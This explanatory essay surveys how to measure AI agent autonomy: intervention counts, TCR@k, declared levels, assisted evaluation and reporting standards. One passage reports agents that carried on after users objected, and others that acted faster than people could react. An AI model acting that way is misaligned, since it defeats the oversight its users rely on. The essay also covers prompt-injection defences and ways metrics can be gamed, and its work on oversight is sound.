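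### Human-in-the-loop load and TCR@k

A benchmark can avoid differences between users by fixing the rule for when a person must intervene. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that read emails, web pages and other material in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. Its rule uses information-flow control, in which software labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before an action with real consequences, such as sending money, the software checks the labels. If they don't satisfy the security policy, a person has to approve the action.

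Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in task $i$ that need approval under this rule, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. The researchers define

$$\text{human-in-the-loop load} = \sum_{\text{completed tasks}} v_i$$

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i \le k}{n}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approval, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on human help. In an invented test, an agent attempts five tasks:

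| Task | Completed | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a meeting time | Yes | 0 |
| Reply to an email | Yes | 1 |
| Pay a bill | Yes | 1 |
| Book a trip | Yes | 4 |
| Reorganise a shared folder | No | 7 |

The human-in-the-loop load is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, because the failed task doesn't count. TCR@0 is 20 per cent, TCR@1 is 60 per cent, and TCR@4 is 80 per cent. Allowing more approvals doesn't raise the rate, since the agent failed the last task regardless. These percentages are more informative than the average of 1.5 approvals per completed task, because they show that one approval is enough for most of the tasks and that the trip, which needed four, is the exception.

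The load is risky to use alone because an agent can lower it by failing. If the agent had failed to book the trip, its load would have fallen from 6 to 2, and an agent that completes nothing has a perfect load of zero. TCR@*k* doesn't have this weakness because every failure lowers it.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential action. The second agent needed it only for actions that failed the policy check. FIDES, an existing design, also hides untrusted text from the part of the agent that plans, so that fewer actions fail the check. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, knows the policy and plans around it. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the average results over five runs were:

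| Agent | Human-in-the-loop load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The first two agents completed the same share of tasks, so the policy checks alone removed a third of the approvals without making the agent better at the work. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7). The extra failures probably explain little of the difference in load.

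On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, the basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia needed none, and it completed as many tasks or more. It also blocked every attack, while 15 to 61 per cent of attacks diverted the basic agent from its task. But the tasks were simple for a system of this kind, because the agent could post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text. The absence of approvals is therefore good evidence that the design works for such tasks, but weak evidence about tasks where the agent has to read a stranger's message before deciding what to do.

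### What the benchmark assumes about people

In these experiments, the researchers counted the actions that would have needed a person's approval, and assumed approval each time instead of asking anyone. Human-in-the-loop load therefore measures how often an agent's rules require help from a person, whereas Anthropic's figures describe what people did.

The assumption seems reasonable for completed tasks, because in a test without attacks every step toward a correct result was presumably acceptable. It is also consistent with the 97 per cent approval rate for commands in Claude Code. It would be a poor assumption for failed tasks, because the agents often repeated blocked actions without making progress, and a person would have stopped them. Kolluri and colleagues therefore leave those tasks out of the load.

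However, leaving out the failures hides some of the work that people would do in practice. In the invented test, someone might approve five changes to the shared folder before realising that the agent was making no progress. Those five approvals would raise the person's workload from 6 to 11 without affecting the published figure. A company that wants to know how much help its staff will have to give an agent should count the failures too, preferably with real people deciding when to give up.

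The policy also covers only security. An action can be based on trustworthy data and still be wrong, for example because the agent has misread a date. The researchers say their method can replace approvals as a defence against attacks, but not as a check for such mistakes. So a TCR@0 of 59 per cent doesn't mean that people could safely ignore 59 per cent of the tasks.

### One permission for ten actions

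Prudentia can request a second kind of permission, called an endorsement. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The email comes from outside, so the software treats it as untrusted, and the user would normally have to approve each of the ten actions. With an endorsement, the user instead confirms that the email is trustworthy, and the agent can then carry out all ten items without further approval.

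When a user endorses an email listing ten tasks instead of approving each action, the number of interventions falls from ten to one because one broad permission has replaced ten narrow ones. The agent still performs the same ten actions. If the seventh item is "delete the old invoices" and the agent picks the wrong folder, a user who approves each action could notice the folder's name, but a user who endorsed the email has seen only the instruction, which was correct.

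The endorsement may still be a good idea. People who face ten prompts in a row may stop reading them, and Kolluri and colleagues cite research on this kind of fatigue. One request that someone reads carefully could be safer than ten unread ones. But the drop from ten interventions to one isn't evidence that the agent needs less trust.

Laboratories already give AI agents broad permissions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that plans and runs experiments on laboratory instruments. A person approves a whole campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. The agent can then submit samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements, but it can't use a sample outside the approved set or exceed the budget. A person can withdraw its permission at any time. A campaign of 50 measurements therefore needs one approval instead of 50.

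An intervention log should therefore record how many actions each permission covered and what limits came with it. For the to-do list, the log would then show either ten approvals for one action each or one approval for all ten, so readers could see that the counts differ because of how permission was given.

### Required checkpoints in laboratory work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a rate for chemistry agents that counts only the human input that a workflow requires:

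$$\text{mandatory human-intervention rate} = \frac{\text{mandatory human gates}}{\text{consequential workflow decisions}}$$

A mandatory gate is a point where the ordinary workflow can't continue until a person acts. Watching the agent, inspecting its results afterwards, stopping it in an emergency and setting its limits at the start don't count as gates if the agent could otherwise carry on. If an agent's workflow involves 20 consequential decisions and has to wait for a chemist at 4 of them, its rate is 20 per cent. The rate doesn't change if the chemist also stops the robot twice because something looks wrong.

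Counting only planned gates makes the rate much less sensitive to nervous or inattentive supervisors than a count of interruptions, and it removes the incentive to step in less to improve the rate. But it also ignores unplanned rescues, which may be the best evidence that an agent isn't ready to work alone. For example, an agent with no gates would have a rate of zero even if a chemist had to save the experiment every hour.

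An intervention rate can distinguish between agents at the same declared level. Li and colleagues' scale bases an agent's level on how much of the research cycle it can complete without a mandatory gate. AutoLabs, which writes and corrects procedures for laboratory robots, is at Level 2 because a person must verify each procedure before a robot runs it. Another Level 2 agent might need a person at five points instead of one. If each workflow has 20 consequential decisions, the intervention rate is 5 per cent for AutoLabs and 25 per cent for the other agent.

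Both parts of the fraction leave room for judgement. The campaign approval in the previous example could count as a gate, because the agent can't start without it, or as setting the limits at the start, which doesn't count and would make the agent's rate zero. Someone also has to decide which decisions are consequential, and a developer could lower the rate without removing any gate by dividing one choice of solvent into five small decisions.

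### Setting up the agent and running it

In a new field, much of the early human input goes into fixing the agent's software and instructions. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for computational materials science, separates these fixes from the help that each run needs. In a case study on alloys, for example, people added rules to stop the agent from interfering with shared processors and fixed a fault that made it restart the same calculation repeatedly. They wrote these corrections into the agent's standing instructions, so nobody had to make them again. *MatHarness* treats only the help needed in each run as a true measure of continuous autonomy.

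The distinction between setup fixes and interventions during runs matters most when an agent is new. If people make 30 fixes during setup and then intervene twice in every run, the average is 32 interventions per run after one run, 5 after ten, and 2.3 after a hundred. The falling average would make the agent seem to improve steadily, even though it needed the same amount of help in each run after setup.

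The report should still include the setup fixes, because someone who plans to use the agent for only three projects will spend more effort on setup than on running it. The assumption that fixes don't recur is also less safe when the work changes, since a new material or computer system may bring new faults. If the report gives both numbers, readers can work out the average for the number of runs they expect.

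### What the human input decides

Even a complete list of interventions can understate people's influence. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long research programme on neural network design. People never chose a hypothesis, wrote code or interpreted a result. But in one intervention, they rewrote the agent's brief to demand bolder ideas and added five example directions. This single entry influenced much of the research that followed, and the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five directions.

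Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure people's influence on an agent's work by attributing decisions instead of counting messages. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as the person's or the agent's. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. A single figure for autonomy would have to average the two, so it would not accurately describe either planning or execution.

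The study also shows that the user affects the rate of human input per action. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt with users whom the classifier rated as novices and 12 with experts, which an analyst could take to mean that the experts had a more autonomous agent. Much of the gap appears to come from differences in the work and the model, because each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about 9 per cent to the number of actions after adjustment for these and several other factors. Experts still got roughly 40 per cent more actions per prompt than novices after this adjustment.

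An intervention count also leaves out who decided that the work needed doing. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply-chain agents, measures the share of tasks that a system generates for itself and combines it with a measure of how far the system depends on outside decisions once it has a task. An agent that reorders stock ten times on instruction, without further help, would score well only on the second measure. An agent that notices a shortage and places the order itself would score well on both measures, although the intervention count would be zero for both agents.

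## Choosing between intervention counts and declared levels

A company choosing an AI agent could go by the autonomy level its developer declares or by how often people intervened when others used it. The three main arguments for relying on the intervention count are each partly right, but they don't justify replacing the level with it. They are that the count comes from observation, that it changes as the system changes, and that it distinguishes systems with the same level.

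### The case for counts

A developer can declare that an agent needs people only for approvals without having watched anyone use it. An intervention log records what people did, but only in one deployment. Anthropic argues that tests before release can't fully capture an agent's autonomy, because autonomy depends partly on the user and the product. For the same reason, a buyer can learn only a limited amount from another customer's log. If a law firm's staff stepped in twice per task, a hospital with different permissions and less experienced staff might step in ten times, or never. The law firm can still use its count to judge how much help the agent needs in its own office.

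Counts also respond to changes in the system. An agent's intervention rate may fall within a week of a good software update, while its declared level can stay the same through dozens of updates. However, the rate can fall just as fast when someone changes a setting. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent that calls for a person after a set number of failures. When the task was crafting a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut human participation from nearly 30 per cent to 10 per cent, but the success rate dropped sharply with limits above three. On an easier task, crafting a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five. A developer who looked only at human participation might keep raising the limit on both tasks.

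There is good experimental evidence that intervention counts can distinguish systems at the same declared level. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, then ran seven models on them in the same software. A language model played the original user and sent a message when the agent's work called for one. An explicit correction counted as 1 and a hint of doubt as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63 per cent of runs with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40 per cent with a score of 2.17.

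The correction scores ranked the models in much the same order as their success rates did (correlation −0.92), so they added little to the ranking. Some of that correlation is almost automatic, because the simulated user corrects work that is going wrong. The scores are more useful as a measure of the burden on the user. They can be compared across models only because every model attempted the same tasks. In ordinary use, an agent that resets passwords will probably need less help than one that moves databases, even if it is much less capable.

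The hardest objection to answer is that an agent nobody watches has a perfect count of zero interventions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes users who relied on flawed output without noticing, and agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react. In one case, an academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication. A logged intervention also doesn't prove that the person regained control. When interventions failed with less autonomous agents, the most common reason was that the agent carried on after the user objected (25 of 42 incidents).

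People also let errors pass even when they notice them. In the user study for *Magentic-UI* (2025), a web agent that works alongside its user, one participant saw the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Asking users how closely they supervised won't reliably reveal what intervention counts miss. In a preliminary study with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight.

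### What a level can settle in advance

Interventions can be counted only after people have used the system, but some decisions must be made earlier. A car's first buyer, for example, can use its declared driving level to determine whether to watch the road. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that autonomy levels for AI agents can help organisations divide accountability and liability between users and developers.

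Suppose an accounts department installs an agent that pays invoices, and the agent's declared level makes a clerk the approver. The clerk knows from the first day that she has to check each payment, and the developer knows it has to give her a way to do so. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can ask whether she approved the payment. A record of 40 approvals last month wouldn't establish whose job it was to check that payment.

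A level can also set a limit. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment would require renewing the certificate.

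A declared level only assigns a duty, and a clerk who must approve each payment may do so without reading it. The levels for AI agents are also less settled than those for driving. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales on which "Level 3" means different things. On one, the AI is an equal collaborator. On another, it performs most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it leads the work and consults the user. A developer that declares a level therefore has to name the scale.

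### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
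| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks advice on its plan and sources, but the user may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format |
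| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability by keeping the model, tools and environment the same in every row. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator can do little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

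These levels clearly define what the user has to do, but they are a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The risks are similar, but a safety test that checks only what agents can do alone would pass the Level 4 agent. Counting the approvals it needs would show that the two agents differ by only one.

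### Working out a level from the help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues also sketch a procedure, assisted evaluation, for finding an agent's level by observation. A standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps with a set of tasks and logs the help:

1. The evaluator chooses a success threshold and runs the agent without help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
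2. If it falls short, the evaluator runs the tasks again and lets the user approve or reject actions, as at Level 4. If the agent still falls short, the user also gives advice in the next round, as at Level 3. The help increases in this way until the agent succeeds.
3. The evaluator compares the log with the descriptions of the levels and assigns the one that fits.

To save money, an evaluator can start at the level they expect, then try less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails.

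An agent's level can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold used to assign it. Suppose an agent completes 72 per cent of tasks alone, 84 per cent with approvals and 93 per cent with advice. It is at Level 3 if the threshold is an overall completion rate of 90 per cent, Level 4 if the threshold is 80 per cent, and Level 5 if it is 70 per cent.

Assisted evaluation partly combines the two approaches, because it bases the level on a record of human help instead of the developer's description. But the level leaves out most of that record. Over 100 tasks, an agent that needs one piece of advice and an agent that needs 200 could both be rated Level 3, so the evaluator should publish the counts as well.

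More fundamentally, the procedure mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. Their definition concerns the involvement a developer designs for, but the evaluation measures the help an agent needs to succeed. A weak agent that has no way to accept help is at Level 5 by design, yet it might never reach the threshold, in which case the procedure would give it no level.

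Evidence that an agent needs advice to succeed doesn't show that it will wait for advice, because it may carry on alone and fail. A certifier would have to test separately whether the agent waits, for example by giving it decisions that it should refer to the user and recording whether it stops.

Each round also gives the agent another attempt. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing each round, whatever help it gets, has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The evaluator should therefore repeat each round several times before concluding that the agent passed because of the help.

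Feng and colleagues report no test of the procedure. *Magentic-UI* comes closest to the procedure's early rounds, comparing the same agent working alone and with a simulated helper on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agent requested help in 10 per cent of the tasks. *SWE-Together* is also related, but its simulated user offers corrections that the agent hasn't requested. Neither study increases the help role by role and then assigns a level.

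Both studies also used simulated users, who may not help as real people would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when an interaction went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. In the invented evaluation, a 9-point increase would raise the agent's success rate with approvals alone from 84 to 93 per cent and move it from Level 3 to Level 4.

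When four annotators compared real users with the simulated users in *SWE-Together*, they picked the simulated one as real 46 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulator's messages look natural, but weaker evidence that a real user would have intervened equally often.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model read the record of a task and grade the agent's autonomy directly. A grade of 3 means the agent needed several meaningful interventions, and a 4 means it needed only limited steering. Essential questions about things only the user could know don't lower the grade, which is sensible, since even a perfect agent would have to ask them. However, the grades also reflect how much of the work the agent finished, so a low grade could mean the agent needed a lot of steering,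 failed, or both.

### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues assess autonomy without running the agent. They scored ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, as having lower, middle or higher autonomy on each of five attributes: the actions an application can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its component agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it.

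Some scores depend largely on one setting in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, while one set to "never" runs without waiting for human input. Seven of the ten applications scored at the highest autonomy level for human involvement.

Code inspection takes few resources, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment, so it makes sense as a first check before installation. Three raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on the actions that an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools.

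Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact, and AutoGen is an example. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An inspector who relied on the main setting would conclude that a person guides every step, even if the agent usually runs unattended. Code inspection is therefore better as an independent check on a declared level than as a measure of autonomy in practice.

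### Finding the hardest task an agent can do alone

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy by the most complex tasks it completes reliably without human help. They divide records of agents' work into small steps, each with its own goal, and use the number of steps as a measure of complexity. If SR(*k*) is the success rate on tasks with *k* steps and *H* is the success rate that the user requires, then

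$$\text{autonomy} = \max\{k : SR(k) \ge H\}$$

For example, an agent might succeed on 96 per cent of one-step tasks, 91 per cent of two-step tasks, 84 per cent of three-step tasks and 67 per cent of four-step tasks. If the user requires an 80 per cent success rate, the agent's autonomy is 3. Someone with a six-step job could then divide it into two three-step tasks and check the work in between.

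This measure accounts directly for task difficulty, which an intervention count leaves out. But in Feng and colleagues' terms, it measures capability. If a developer made the agent request permission before every step, its autonomy by this definition would still be 3, because the definition concerns what the agent could do alone.

The formula can also give too high a figure, because it takes the highest complexity at which the agent passes, even if the agent fails simpler tasks. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Requiring the agent to pass at every complexity up to *k* would be safer.

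The number of steps is only a rough guide to a task's difficulty, since it does not reflect how the steps depend on each other or how uncertain the situation is. To check this measure, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity, and it judged the one with more steps to be more complex in 82.6 per cent of the comparisons. Ranking agents is even harder, because different benchmarks often test different combinations of model and software. Wang and colleagues could make fair comparisons on only a few coding benchmarks.

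### One comparison with several winners

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 office tasks, and both are declared to operate at a level where the user is an approver. A task is complete when the user accepts the result. Agent A completes 95 tasks with 40 interventions, and agent B completes 70 with 5.

The agents completed every task that had an intervention. Thirty of A's tasks needed one intervention and five needed two, while B needed one intervention in each of five tasks. An intervention took 2 minutes for A and 6 for B. A person then did each unfinished task by hand in 20 minutes, and an auditor checked every accepted result for errors that the user had missed. In the table, TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completed without intervention, and TCR@1 is the share it completed with at most one.

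| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95 | 70 | A |
| Interventions per task attempted | 0.40 | 0.05 | B |
| TCR@0 | 60% | 65% | B |
| TCR@1 | 90% | 70% | A |
| Human minutes on interventions | 80 | 30 | B |
| Human minutes including unfinished tasks | 180 | 630 | A |
| Undetected errors | 9 | 2 | B |

Someone who wants to run an agent unattended overnight should look at TCR@0. B leads by five percentage points on that measure, but with only 100 tasks, the gap could easily be chance. An office that always has someone available would do better with A, which saves 450 minutes of human work even though people step in eight times as often.

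If each undetected error takes more than about 64 minutes to fix, B needs less human time overall, which could reverse that choice. A is probably still the better agent for drafting internal notes, but B may be better for paying suppliers. The difference between 9 and 2 errors could be chance, so the auditor should check more tasks before anyone relies on this comparison.

An assisted evaluation wouldn't settle the matter. If each agent, with nobody standing by, completed the same tasks it completed here without intervention, a 65 per cent threshold would put B at Level 5 and A at a lower level. With a 90 per cent threshold, A would pass with the help it received and B would not.

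### A minimum report

A buyer can answer such questions only if the developer publishes more than one figure. Next to the declared level, a useful report on agent A would have at least these ten entries:

| Entry | Agent A |
|---|---|
| Event definition | Any human input between the start of a task and the user's decision on the result; messages less than a minute apart count as one intervention |
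| Task set | 100 requests from one company's office staff, chosen at random before the test |
| Permissions | Can read shared files; needs approval to send emails or spend money; requests help after two failed attempts |
| Supervisor | Six employees with at least a month's experience of the agent, who did other work while it ran |
| Exposure | 100 tasks with one attempt each; 31 hours of running time |
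| Counts by type | 22 approvals, 10 answers to the agent's questions and 8 corrections |
| Human time | 80 minutes on interventions and 100 on unfinished tasks, excluding time spent reading results |
| Success | 95 results accepted, 60 of them without an intervention |
| Missed errors | 9, from an audit of all 95 accepted results |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for TCR@0: 50% to 70% |

The permissions entry should include any threshold that makes the agent stop and request help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends this for robots, because a robot's intervention rate depends heavily on how its developers calibrate the system that detects trouble. The counts should also show how interventions were spread across tasks. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, requests needed a mean of 2.9 interventions and a median of 2, which suggests that a minority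 of requests took much more of people's attention. For agent A, the report could add that 65 tasks needed no intervention, 30 needed one and 5 needed two.

Missed errors take the most work to measure. As with cars, a developer can audit a random sample and test supervisors with planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. A similar test on agent A's six supervisors would show how often they accept work that only looks right.

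Driverless-car companies have argued that intervention rates without a common standard could mislead the public. These entries would let a reader see when two developers' rates aren't comparable, though they wouldn't make the rates comparable. A developer that can't provide all ten should at least keep the entries for permissions, supervisor and missed errors, because without them a buyer can't tell an agent that rarely needs help from one that nobody is checking.
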